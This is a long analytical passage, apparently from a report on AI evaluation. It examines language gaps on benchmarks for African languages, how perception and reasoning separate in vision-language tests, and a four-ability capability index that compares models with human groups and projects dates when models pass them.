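A translated exam contains little about the lives of the people who speak the language. Tests written in the language can include local knowledge and avoid translation errors, but their questions differ from the English ones, so a lower score could mean that the questions are harder. *Global PIQA* (2025) uses both approaches. More than 350 researchers wrote commonsense questions by hand for over 100 languages, and more than half refer to local foods, customs or other cultural details. A separate set contains questions that depend less on culture, translated into 131 language varieties. The best models did well overall but worse in languages with fewer resources, and the accuracy gap between languages reached 68% on the translated set.

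Model scores vary widely among African languages. In *Bridging the Gap* (2024), GPT-4o scored 12 to 20 points lower on average in 11 African languages than in English. Its scores in Bambara were 23 to 56 points lower than in Afrikaans, depending on the benchmark. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) used AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in 14 African languages. Gemini 2.0 identified the topics of texts in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English, but it did worst in Wolof, Luganda and Oromo. Translation was the hardest of the seven tasks for models, since it requires them to write in the language as well as understand it.

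Memorised questions can also hide a gap between languages. In *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025) translated 100 existing English templates for school mathematics problems into five languages, had native speakers check the translations, and then filled in new names and numbers. Six open models scored 49% to 87% in English but 4% to 14% in Yoruba.

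The differences between these models in Yoruba were not consistent across tests. Aya-23-35B outranked Qwen3-8B on a reading test but not on an instruction-following test. All six models scored below 32% on the reading test, where guessing gives 25%, so their order there may be mostly noise.

Small tests add to the problem. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) compared saved versions of the same small models during training. From one version to the next, scores changed by up to 16 points on a test in Igbo and up to 10 on a test in Yoruba, but by about one point on German tests. A residual of ten points on a single Igbo test would therefore be weak evidence of a difference in skill.

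### Training data, tokenisation and developer priorities

The amount of available text probably explains much of the shared gap. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Swahili had the most data of the 14 languages and the best results, while languages with little data, such as Wolof, had the weakest. But the same text is available to every developer, so a shortage of text alone can't explain why models with equal English scores differ in other languages.

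Developers may collect different amounts of text in a given language. Google's Gemma3-27B scored five points lower than Qwen3-32B in English on MMLU-ProX, but more than twice as high in Zulu (40.7% to 17.9%). The two models are similar in size, so a difference in training data is a plausible cause. Qwen3's training data covered 119 languages and dialects, but that count doesn't show how much text came from each. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a gap like this reflects a developer's priorities or the data it happened to have.

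Model size also matters. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 12.6 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter version in English and 20.5 points higher in Wolof. This fits the earlier finding from the Open LLM Leaderboard that larger models do better on MMLU-Pro than their general ability predicts. But Gemma3-27B beat the much larger Llama3.3-70B in Telugu, Swahili and Zulu.

Tokenisation, the splitting of text into the short pieces a model processes, is a weaker explanation. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), the same content takes 2.3 to 2.9 times as many tokens in Zulu as in English, depending on the tokeniser, which makes Zulu more expensive to process and leaves less room for long texts. However, DeepSeek's and Qwen3's tokenisers use almost exactly the same number of tokens for Zulu (2.87 times the English number), yet DeepSeek-R1 scored 21 points higher than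 Qwen3-235B. Wolof takes only 1.5 to 1.7 times as many tokens as English, but the models in the MMLU-ProX table did worse on average in Wolof than in Zulu.

Training in reasoning can also produce a language residual. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3's base model further in reasoning, so R1 and V3 have the same size and tokenizer and largely the same training text. They score the same in English, but R1 scores 14 points higher in Zulu and 12 higher in Swahili. This may be because working through a question step by step helps a model recover the meaning of a sentence it only partly understands. The benefit varies by language, though. Turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode raised its Telugu score from 51.0% to 70.3% but lowered its Yoruba score from 25.7% to 18.8%.

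### The gap at the frontier

The best evidence on recent models comes from a developer's own tests. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists Claude models' scores in other languages as percentages of each model's English score, and an earlier version of the page gives figures for older models.

| Model | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 72.9% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 85.9% | 83.9% | 64.9% |
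| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 92.4% | 89.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.4% | 87.1% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95.2% | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

The gap has narrowed a great deal on this kind of test. The older and newer figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic switched from one translation of MMLU to another, and the newer models used their maximum reasoning effort. But the improvement from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4 came before the switch. Part of the narrowing could also be a ceiling effect, since a model near the maximum score in English can improve little there while its other languages catch up.

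General capability could account for most of this improvement. Within the newest group, the models rank in the same order in all three languages, and the gap in Yoruba is largest for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model. One exception is the step from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, when relative scores rose in Bengali, stayed level in Yoruba and fell by two points in Swahili. Researchers would need to see such exceptions repeatedly, on more than one test and with the English scores reported, to show that performance in these languages improves independently of general capability. Anthropic's tables also omit Wolof and Bambara, two of the languages in which earlier models did worst.

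## Visual perception and visual reasoning tests

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. To answer a question about a picture, it has to extract the relevant information and then reason about it. If it wrongly identifies which bar in a chart grew faster, it may have misread a bar, or it may have read every bar correctly and compared the wrong numbers. Both errors lower a single "multimodal" score in the same way.

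The general factor should predict much of the reasoning part of a visual test, because text benchmarks also measure reasoning. Text benchmarks have no equivalent of reading a bar's height, so differences in that skill are more likely to remain in the residual. In Epoch AI's data, the two visual tests VideoMME and VPCT moved together while GeoBench followed another pattern, which would be less surprising if visual tests combine perception and reasoning in different proportions.

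### Scores with the image removed

In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) combined 33 existing datasets into DatBench, which covers nine visual skills. They tested 27 open models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and also asked every question without its image as a blind baseline. Some questions don't need the image. For example, a model can correctly answer "What color is the toilet?" by guessing white.

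Together, the 27 models could answer more than 70% of the general visual questions without the image. This figure doesn't measure how well a typical model does without the image, because an open-ended question could count as solvable if just one model answered it correctly without it.

A model's vision delta is its score with the image minus its score without it. It averaged 60.2 points for counting and 42.3 for grounding (locating the object a phrase describes), but only 14.9 for spatial reasoning and 13.0 for mathematics.

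Suppose two models take a visual mathematics test:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the image | 60% | 55% |
| Score without the image | 45% | 30% |
| Vision delta | 15 points | 25 points |
| Delta as a share of the questions missed without the image | 15/55 = 27% | 25/70 = 36% |

Model A ranks first, but Model B gains more from the images. A scores 15 points higher without the image, but the image adds 10 points more to B's score, which leaves A five points ahead. The last row adjusts for A having fewer questions left to gain. On either measure, ranking the models by total score would hide B's visual advantage.

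A delta may be low either because models guess from the text or because they do badly even with the image. On DatBench, the best model scored only 43.4% in mathematics and 36.8% in spatial reasoning, which leaves less room for a large delta than in an easy category.

A blind baseline also can't separate perception from reasoning. Without the diagram, a model has no angles to reason about, so the improvement in its score on a geometry problem when the diagram is included reflects both reading the diagram and solving the problem.

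### Correlations between visual skills in small models

Joshi and colleagues correlated the skill scores across 26 models. The intervals below are what these correlations would have if the 26 models were independent cases:

| Pair of skills | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Charts and general visual questions | 0.90 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| General visual questions and mathematics | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
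| Mathematics and spatial reasoning | −0.19 | −0.54 to 0.21 |
| Grounding and reading text in scenes | −0.19 | −0.54 to 0.21 |
| Grounding and understanding documents | −0.29 | −0.61 to 0.11 |

They describe a reasoning cluster of charts, mathematics and general questions, and a perception cluster of reading text, spatial reasoning and diagrams. The interval for the correlation between mathematics and spatial reasoning includes zero, so the data can't establish that the two conflict. But its upper end is 0.21, far below the correlations of about 0.7 that are common between benchmarks, so a single ability poorly explains both sets of scores.

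This is evidence that some perceptual skills are separate from reasoning, but not that a single visual factor underlies all those skills. Grounding and reading text both depend heavily on perception, and they were not positively correlated either.

The intervals understate the true uncertainty because 21 of the 27 models tested belong to the Qwen or InternVL families. The nine skills also produce 36 pairs, so a few correlations would come out low by chance. Individual models can also strongly affect the correlations. For example, R-4B scored highest in mathematics (43.4%) and lowest in spatial reasoning (11.4%), while GLM-4.1V-9B scored highest in spatial reasoning (36.8%) but only 17.4% in mathematics.

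The way a model produces its answers may also contribute. "Thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, scored about 37% higher in mathematics than their standard counterparts in relative terms, but about 54% lower in reading text. Mixing the two kinds of model in one sample lowers the correlation between reasoning and perception. Joshi and colleagues attribute the losses to unproductive loops of reasoning, though their limit of 4,096 tokens per answer may also have cut some of these answers short.

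These small models also vary less in general capability than a sample that extended to frontier models would, so specialised skills account for more of the variation in their scores.

### One component for six kinds of video question

A study with a wider range of models found almost the opposite. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, tested 27 models on 8,000 questions about real videos. The questions fall into six categories, including tracking hidden objects, predicting what will happen next, switching viewpoints and inferring the intentions behind people's actions. Rank correlations between the categories ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 across all 15 pairs, with a median of 0.85. The first principal component accounted for 96.56% of the variance, and parallel analysis retained only that component.

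Three very weak models inflate this percentage. They scored between 11% and 16% overall, while the other 24 scored between 39% and 57%. When recalculated from the published category scores without these three, the first component explains about 87% of the variance, so the unexplained share rises from about 3% to 13%. Gu and colleagues found that the result was stable when they left out one model at a time, but at least two of the weak models always remained in the sample.

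Parallel analysis also had no realistic chance of finding a second component. If each category contributes one unit of variance, the total is six. The first component accounts for 5.8 units, which leaves 0.2 for all the others. In random tables of this size, the second component typically accounts for more than one unit, so a small second component would fail the test even if it were real. It would still fail if the three weak models were excluded, because only about 0.8 units would remain.

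The more basic limitation is that all six categories consist of questions about videos, so their common component could be general capability, a visual factor or both. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the same models' scores on text benchmarks.

Gu and colleagues then checked how often the models failed because they had not recognised something in the frames. They paired 200 of the questions with simple control questions about the same frames, such as whether an object was present or what action was taking place. Six of the seven models answered 70.5% to 86.0% of the controls correctly, 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points higher than on the original questions. Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model, scored 40.5% on the controls and 38.0% on the original questions. Basic recognition therefore seems to limit the smallest model, while the others often recognise something needed for the answer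 and still get it wrong.

Not all the remaining errors are failures of reasoning, however. Raters classified 300 errors from three models and found that 12% were simple failures of perception. The largest group, at 29%, was mistakes about where or when something happened in the video. Following several moving objects at once could count as perception or as reasoning, and the control questions test only simpler observations.

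The models also lagged far behind people. Eleven annotators averaged 90.6%, compared with 57.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model. Some of this gap may be because each model received only 16 frames per video.

### Correlations with other visual tests

*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisFactor, a benchmark of 20 visual tests taken from a 1976 kit for measuring narrow cognitive abilities in people. The tests include mental rotation, paper folding and finding shapes hidden in a pattern. The current version covers 39 models.

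They correlated total scores on VisFactor with published results on other visual benchmarks:

| Other benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with VisFactor |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | Visual logic puzzles | 0.93 |
| MMMU-Pro | University-level exam questions with images | 0.81 |
| VisualSphinx | Visual logic puzzles | 0.23 |
| GamiBench | Origami folding | 0.22 |
| OCRBench-v2 | Reading text in images | 0.02 |
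| MathVista | Mathematics with images | −0.49 |

VisFactor's correlation of 0.81 with MMMU-Pro counts against a strongly separate visual factor, because MMMU-Pro requires a lot of knowledge and reasoning. Its correlation of 0.02 with OCRBench-v2 suggests that reading text is a different skill from those VisFactor measures. This fits the DatBench result that visual skills can diverge.

Huang and colleagues interpret the low correlations as a sign that VisFactor measures something new. But VisFactor includes paper folding, so a spatial factor should also raise its correlation with an origami test. Logic puzzles have one correlation of 0.93 and another of 0.23, a difference that is hard to explain by content alone.

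Small samples may explain much of this. Huang and colleagues warn that some correlations are based on only a few models, because the original papers reported few. With eight models, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.81, and from about −0.89 to 0.33 for a correlation of −0.49.

The correlations within VisFactor use all the models and are more informative. Tests of the same ability correlated at 0.70 on average, and tests of different abilities at 0.49. When Huang and colleagues subtracted each model's average score to remove its overall level, the correlations fell to 0.23 within abilities and −0.06 between them. With 20 tests, subtracting the average gives correlations of about −1/19, or −0.05, even when the tests are unrelated, so −0.06 is close to what one would expect from no relationship. The 0.23 is above this baseline and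 suggests several narrow visual factors.

However, only 14 of the 190 pairs of tests measure the same ability. Subtracting an average also assumes that every test depends equally on general capability. If two tests depend on it more than the rest, they will remain correlated after the subtraction, even if they share no narrower skill.

The test kit that VisFactor draws on has another 45 tests that need no images, which could supply the missing comparison with text. GPT-5.5 scored 82.9% on these and 55.9% on the visual tests. Running both sets on all 39 models would show whether the visual tests have something in common that the text tests lack.

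### Geometry problems in pictures and in words

A blind baseline removes the image and gives the model nothing in its place. Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, instead replaced the image with a complete description in words. Their benchmark, MathLens, contains 926 geometry problems. Each starts from a list of facts $S$, such as "angle ABC is 50°", and an operation $\varphi$, such as "compute angle A". The correct answer is

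$$A = f(\varphi, S)$$

A program turns the same facts into a diagram, a written description and a set of short questions about individual facts, averaging seven per problem. The three versions serve different purposes:

- The short questions test perception. For example, a model may have to say which angle in the diagram measures 50°.
- The written description tests reasoning, since the model no longer has to read a diagram.
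- The original problem with its diagram requires both skills together.

If a model misreads the 50° angle, Chung and colleagues count the error as a perception failure. If it can't solve the problem even from the written description, they count it as a reasoning failure. Sometimes a model answers all the short questions correctly and solves the written version, but still gets the problem with the diagram wrong. They call these errors "multimodal-specific".

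Such an error may mean that the model has trouble combining two skills it has separately. It may also be a perception failure that the short questions missed. Some of these questions have only two options, so a model that can't read a fact would still guess correctly half the time. Chung and colleagues also note that the category may include trouble finding the relevant part of a diagram. Chance can also contribute, because a model that solves the written version once might fail on a slightly different wording.

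### Evidence from training

Correlations between finished models can't show where a skill comes from. Training experiments can, because they change one ingredient at a time.

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text alone. They then attached an existing vision encoder, which converts images into numerical features, to each model and trained the combined model on about a million captioned images and 3.5 million instruction examples. This visual training was the same for every model, so differences in visual scores had to come from the language model.

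In one experiment, Han and colleagues trained 16 models with 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single kind of text. The models that did best on tests of spatial understanding, counting and visual puzzles were trained on code, mathematics or academic writing, or on text rich in visual description, such as writing about art and food. They found that the benefit of visual description levelled off quickly, while adding more text that involves reasoning kept helping.

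Researchers concluded from more than 100 experiments that visual reasoning comes mainly from language pre-training and carries over to images, while perception depends more on the vision encoder and on training with images. If so, a text-based capability index should largely predict visual reasoning scores, and any variation in visual scores that it leaves unexplained should come mostly from perception.

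The study's design may exaggerate the role of text. Han and colleagues reduced visual training to make the effect of language pre-training easier to see. They also fixed the random seed, so small differences between text sources may not recur with other seeds. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters. Models that learn from images and text together from the start may develop differently.

Chung and colleagues provide partial support by comparing models with 7 to 9 billion parameters before and after further training. Training on written solutions mainly improved results on the written versions of the geometry problems. Subsequent reinforcement learning with images, which rewards correct answers, mainly improved perception. This comparison is less controlled than Han's experiments because the models came from different developers and had different training data.

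Reinforcement learning did little to reduce the multimodal-specific errors, which made up a growing share of the errors that remained. Part of that growth comes from the drop in other errors. For example, if a model makes 20 perception errors, 20 reasoning errors and 10 multimodal-specific errors, and training halves the first two groups but leaves the third unchanged, the multimodal-specific share rises from 20% to 33% even though the model is no worse at combining perception and reasoning.

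Gu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that bears directly on their single component. They trained copies of one model with 4 billion parameters on equal numbers of examples about either people's intentions or physical dynamics:

| Training examples | Gain on intention questions | Gain on dynamics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | 7.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Physical dynamics | 4.3 points | 6.0 points |

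Each kind of training helped most with its own kind of question. Matching the training to the test gave a combined advantage of 7.5 points (interval 3.1 to 12.2). Two categories can therefore correlate strongly across models and still respond differently to training. This fits Burnham's "contingent" reading, in which scores rise together partly because developers work on many skills at once. But each kind of training also helped with the other questions, so the skills were not fully separate.

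### Models from 2026 on tests that people find easy

To provide a human reference for VisFactor, Huang and colleagues gave a sample of its questions to 31 university students, who averaged 78.8%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, averaged 21.3%. Two models from early 2026 did much better, with 54.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55.9% for GPT-5.5. The following table shows scores (%) on some of the tests where students scored above 90%:

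| Test | Task | Students | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture-Number | Recall the number paired with a picture | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Copying | Find where a line figure ends on a grid | 98.3 | 0 | 81.2 | 90.6 |
| Map Planning | Find the shortest route on a map | 96.7 | 17.5 | 35.0 | 87.5 |
| Cube Comparisons | Decide whether two drawings can show the same cube | 98.3 | 28.6 | 59.5 | 57.1 |
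| Map Memory | Recognise parts of a map shown earlier | 98.3 | 66.7 | 95.8 | 58.3 |
| Surface Development | Match the edges of a flat pattern and a folded object | 95.0 | 5.0 | 60.0 | 46.7 |
| Identical Pictures | Find the picture that matches a target | 91.7 | 49.0 | 46.9 | 39.6 |

The two 2026 models have similar averages but very different scores on individual tests. GPT-5.5 is 52 points ahead in Map Planning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is 37 points ahead in Map Memory. These tests have 40 and 24 questions respectively, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. Newer models have appeared since, and VisFactor scores were rising quickly, so these figures describe early 2026 rather than a lasting limit.

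Memorised questions probably don't explain the largest improvements. On newly generated questions of the same type and difficulty, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in Copying and 95% in Map Planning. It did worse on new Cube Comparisons questions, scoring 35.7%, so its result on the original version may overstate that skill.

The perfect Picture-Number scores probably depend heavily on language. Huang and colleagues replaced the usual pictures of things like a chair or a fish with abstract patterns of lines. With 80 pairs to remember, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93% with the ordinary pictures to 33% with the patterns, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 86% to 10%. The models seem to convert an image into a concept they can name, which works poorly for a shape that has no name.

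More reasoning also helped mainly where words are useful. GPT-5.1's average rose from 19.9% with no reasoning to 30.2% at the highest setting. About 45% of that gain came from a single test, which requires a diagram of how categories such as animals and dogs relate and depends more on knowledge of words than on vision.

Identical Pictures is the clearest exception to the general improvement. The newer models did no better on it than GPT-4.1, although their average scores were more than twice as high. The scoring makes the shortfall look larger, because a model earns a point only if it judges all five options correctly. If the five judgements were independent, GPT-5.5's score of 39.6% would mean it judged each option correctly about 83% of the time, compared with about 98% for students.

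The shortfall is repeatable for at least one model. When Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 at three randomness settings, it scored between 47.9% and 50.0%. If a skill develops separately from general capability, one would expect a reliable score that stays flat as general capability rises. But VisFactor has only one test of this ability, which psychologists call perceptual speed, so we can't tell from its scores whether the models lack a broader skill or have trouble with this particular task.

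## A four-skill refit that separates science knowledge from visual puzzles

Most people find visual puzzles such as VPCT easy and graduate science hard, while the reverse is true for many AI models. Even highly educated people from other fields score slightly below chance on GPQA Diamond. A single capability number therefore can't rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to the data behind Epoch AI's one-number index, treating each group as another model. With all benchmarks included, average people ranked above experts with doctorates. Average people had mostly taken tests that are easy for humans and hard for AI, while people with advanced degrees had mostly taken difficult science tests. The Lab got the expected order only after removing eight of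 the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and VPCT.

In September 2026 the Lab published a version of the index with four abilities instead of one, which let it keep those benchmarks. In this version, science tests and visual puzzles depend mainly on different abilities.

### How four abilities produce one score

The expected score of test-taker $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = g_b + (1-g_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4}\lambda_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\Big)$$

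where $\theta_{mk}$ is the test-taker's ability in skill $k$, $\lambda_{bk}$ is the benchmark's loading on that skill, and $d_b$ is its difficulty. $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. The guessing floor $g_b$ is the score that guessing would give, such as 0.25 on a four-option exam. No loading can be negative, so more of any skill never lowers an expected score. As in the current ECI, each benchmark has its own noise level.

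Because the formula adds the weighted abilities together, a strong skill can make up for a weak one. Suppose a four-option exam has a difficulty of 1 and loadings of 1 on science and 0.5 on puzzles:

| Test-taker | Science ability | Puzzle ability | Weighted sum | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 62.5% |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 62.5% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45.2% |

B knows no more science than C but scores as well as A.

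*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls two abilities non-compensatory when neither can make up for a lack of the other. Reading a diagram and reasoning about it are a likely example.

The Lab also tried a non-compensatory version, which did not converge, and an intermediate one, which needed heavy constraints and predicted scores less well. These results are weak evidence about how the skills combine, because the data are sparse. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have scores, and the model has to estimate each test-taker's four abilities from an average of about six scores.

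### What the four axes contain

The Lab fitted the model without assigning benchmarks to skills in advance, then named each skill after the benchmarks that depended almost entirely on it.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | WMDP Chemistry and Biology, GPQA's science subsets, FrontierMath |
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI, VPCT |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro (long tasks) |
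| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, ARC from AI2, BoolQ (older question-answering tests) |

Chemistry and biology do not separate from each other here, or from research mathematics. The science axis may partly reflect repeated questions. The Lab's table has entries for GPQA Diamond, for its biology and chemistry questions, and for the biology and chemistry questions in the main GPQA set. GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA, so a single biology question can count towards three entries, which then correlate partly because they share that question. WMDP does not have this overlap, so its place on the axis is better evidence that the benchmarks measure something in common.

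The Fluid Intelligence axis is also narrower than its name suggests. Two of its three leading benchmarks are versions of the same grid puzzle, and only VPCT requires interpreting a drawing of a physical scene. The axis therefore isn't a measure of general visual ability, which includes tasks as different as reading text in images and identifying where a photograph was taken.

The Legacy QA axis may reflect when its benchmarks were used more than which skills they test. Researchers last ran its eight most typical benchmarks on models from mid-2024 or earlier, and most of those models already scored around 90%. No frontier model has a score on any of the eight.

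### Prediction of left-out scores

The Lab compared versions of the index by estimating how well each one would predict a score from all the other scores. For each version, it added up the logarithm of the probability density given to each true score in the table, so a higher total means better predictions.

| Version | Shortfall compared with the final version | Different sets of axes across runs |
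|---|---|---|
| One ability | 1,000 ± 33 | 1 |
| Three abilities, both assumptions | 191 ± 14 | 2 |
| Four abilities, human ordering only | 109 ± 17 | 2 |
| Four abilities, no added assumptions | 107 ± 18 | 2 |
| Four abilities, both assumptions (final) | 0 | 1 |

The two assumptions are an ordering of the human groups and an expectation that new models improve on their predecessors. About nine tenths of the gain over the one-ability version remains without either assumption, so most of the gain comes from the extra abilities.

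A total gain of 1,000 is hard to interpret without knowing the number of scores. With 3,000 scores, for instance, the gain would average a third of a unit per score, and the final version would give a typical true score about 1.4 times the density. The gain is about 30 times its standard error, so chance can't explain it.

But the test may be easy for a version with several abilities. The Lab treats each reasoning-effort setting as a separate test-taker, so Claude Fable 5 has several rows. When the procedure hides one of its puzzle scores, its scores at other settings remain. A version with four abilities can use them to estimate whether the model is unusually good or bad at puzzles, but a version with one ability can't. The overlapping GPQA entries give a similar advantage. Hiding every puzzle score from a whole family of models would better test whether the axes predict anything about a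 model that nobody has tested on puzzles.

The Lab's comparison covers one, three and four abilities, so it doesn't show that four is the right number.

### Why repeated runs found different axes

Factor models have a general problem that more computing time doesn't solve. As *Inferring constructs of effective teaching from classroom observations* (2015) notes, the loadings are not unique, because rotating the axes and the abilities together leaves every prediction unchanged. Requiring loadings to be zero or more rules out many of these rotations, but not all of them. The two solutions below both meet that requirement:

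| | Solution 1 (skills 1 and 2) | Solution 2 (skills 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Science test's loadings | 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.95 and 0 |
| Puzzle test's loadings | 0.30 and 0.90 | 0.57 and 0.76 |
| One test-taker's abilities | 1 and 0 | 0.95 and −0.32 |
| Weighted sum on the science test | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weighted sum on the puzzle test | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the first solution, each test depends a little on the other skill. In the second, the science test depends on only one skill, while the puzzle test depends heavily on both. Both solutions predict exactly the same scores, but the test-taker's second ability is average in the first and below average in the second.

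The Lab ran its four-skill model 12 times without added assumptions, and the runs split between two sets of axes. It then required some human groups to be at least as good as others at every skill, such as specialists compared with educated non-specialists. This reduced numerical warnings from 778 to 80, but the runs still split and predictions did not improve.

The runs produced the same set of axes only after the Lab added an assumption that each release in a model family, such as Claude Opus, tends to have higher abilities than the previous one. The assumed improvement was larger when the releases were further apart in time. The data could still override this assumption.

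This assumption is a sensible way to fill gaps, but it makes the result less useful for detecting whether one skill is progressing independently of the others. If a new model has no puzzle scores, the assumption still raises its estimated puzzle ability, so a skill that had stopped improving could appear to be rising until someone tested newer models on it. The Lab recognises this problem on the Legacy QA axis, where the positions of recent models come from this assumption, and leaves that axis out of its forecasts.

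Even with both assumptions, six of the final ten runs give one set of positions for the human groups and four give another. The two sets describe the scores equally well. In the four runs, the human groups are on average 2.71 units lower on the agentic axis and 0.71 higher on the puzzle axis than in the other six. On the science axis, the two sets differ by only 0.04 units. For comparison, the Lab normally included a model in its forecasts only if the standard deviation of the model's estimated ability was below 0.33.

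How often runs reach each solution depends partly on where they start, so the six-to-four split doesn't mean the first set is 60% likely to be right. Frontier models have about the same positions in both sets. Eighteen older or small models change position between the sets, but only on the agentic axis.

### How including people can separate the axes

Combining old and new models makes benchmarks look more alike, because the new models do better on all of them. Adding people can have the opposite effect, because they do better than the models on some tests and worse on others.

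Suppose science and puzzle scores have a correlation of 0.8 both among models and among people. Both scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, but people average two standard deviations higher than models on puzzles and two lower on science. If people make up a tenth of the combined sample, the difference between the groups subtracts 0.1 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.36 from the covariance and adds 0.36 to each variance. The correlation falls to (0.8 − 0.36) / (1 + 0.36), or about 0.32. An analyst looking at the combined sample would see two largely separate skills, even though models that are good at one are usually good at the other.

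Pooling groups can also hide the structure within each one. *Participatory Development and Psychometric Evaluation of the Introspective Predictive Processing Inventory* found one factor in questionnaire responses from autistic and non-autistic adults combined, but two when each group was analyzed separately.

The Lab's data contain only nine human groups, with about 50 scores in total. If there were 450 test-takers, the groups would make up 2% of them, and the correlation in the example would fall only to about 0.67. The human scores could directly account for a predictive gain of 1,000 only if each contributed about 20 units, which is implausibly high. So it very probably takes more than one dimension to describe the models' own scores as well.

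It's less clear that model scores alone would produce this split between science and puzzles. In Burnham's analysis, which left out human scores, VPCT and the hardest FrontierMath problems were on the same side of the second component, opposite the agentic tests. This gives some support for a separate agentic axis but none for separating puzzles from science. A few human scores could also affect which of several equally good sets of axes a run produces, even if they add little to the total fit.

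Missing scores may exaggerate the contrast between people and models. In its earlier one-ability study, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had only two to four scores for most human groups. When it filled some gaps by assuming that educated people and experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%, most of the expert groups moved back above average people, though average people still ranked too high. Part of the ranking error therefore came from which groups had taken which tests, and adding abilities to the model is not the only way to fix it.

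Refitting the four-ability model without the human scores would directly test whether the science and puzzle axes remain. None of the versions in the Lab's comparison does this, but its code is public. *Dimensionality and factorial invariance of religiosity among Christians and the religiously unaffiliated*, a study of survey data from many countries, uses a related method that calculates correlations within each group before combining them. The benchmark data include so few human scores that the within-group correlations would have to come almost entirely from models.

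### Human groups and projected crossing dates

On the science axis, the Lab puts the best models above every human group, with probabilities between 0.85 and 0.95. They beat specialists on all three of these tests:

| Test | Specialists with or pursuing doctorates | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP Chemistry | 43.3% | 80.9% |
| WMDP Biology | 60.5% | 87.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.2% | 94.6% |

The Lab attributes this lead more to broad recall than to skill at doing science. A chemist may know one area deeply and miss questions from the rest of the field, while a model's training text covers all of it. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparing people and models on an underlying ability requires measurement invariance, meaning the test must measure the same thing in both. Checking this would involve estimating separate loadings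 for people, and about 50 scores across nine groups are far too few to do that.

The date when models overtook specialists also depends on the version of the index. In the newer four-ability version, every model since 2023 has been above the human groups on the science axis. In the Lab's one-ability study, models overtook specialists in May 2025. One possible reason is that some of the specialists' success on GPQA can count toward their other skills in the newer version, which lowers their estimated science ability.

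In the main set of runs, the best models score above average people on the puzzle axis and at about the level of educated non-specialists. In the other set, they score below average people, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the best models outperform even average people on this axis.

The Lab's forecasts extend the recent rise in the best models' abilities, measured over a year and a half, as a straight line. These are the median dates from the main set of runs:

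| Axis | Human group | Projected crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | Domain Expert | Spring 2027 |
| Fluid Intelligence | Top Performer | Mid-2028 |
| Agentic Capabilities | Skilled Generalist | About August 2026 |
| Agentic Capabilities | Committee of Domain Experts | Mid-2027 |

In the other set of runs, models will soon have passed every human group on the agentic axis. The dates are also uncertain. In the main set, the 95% intervals are several years wider than the 80% ones. In the other set, the 95% intervals are fairly narrow on the puzzle axis but very wide on the agentic one.

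The human estimates in these forecasts rest on weaker evidence than the model trend. The Domain Expert group has no score on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the three benchmarks that define the puzzle axis. Its position on that axis depends on other tests and on the assumption that specialists are at least as good as educated non-specialists, who have a score on only one of the three (98% on ARC-AGI). The Top Performer group has only two scores in total, 94.4% on BBH and 90% on GeoBench.

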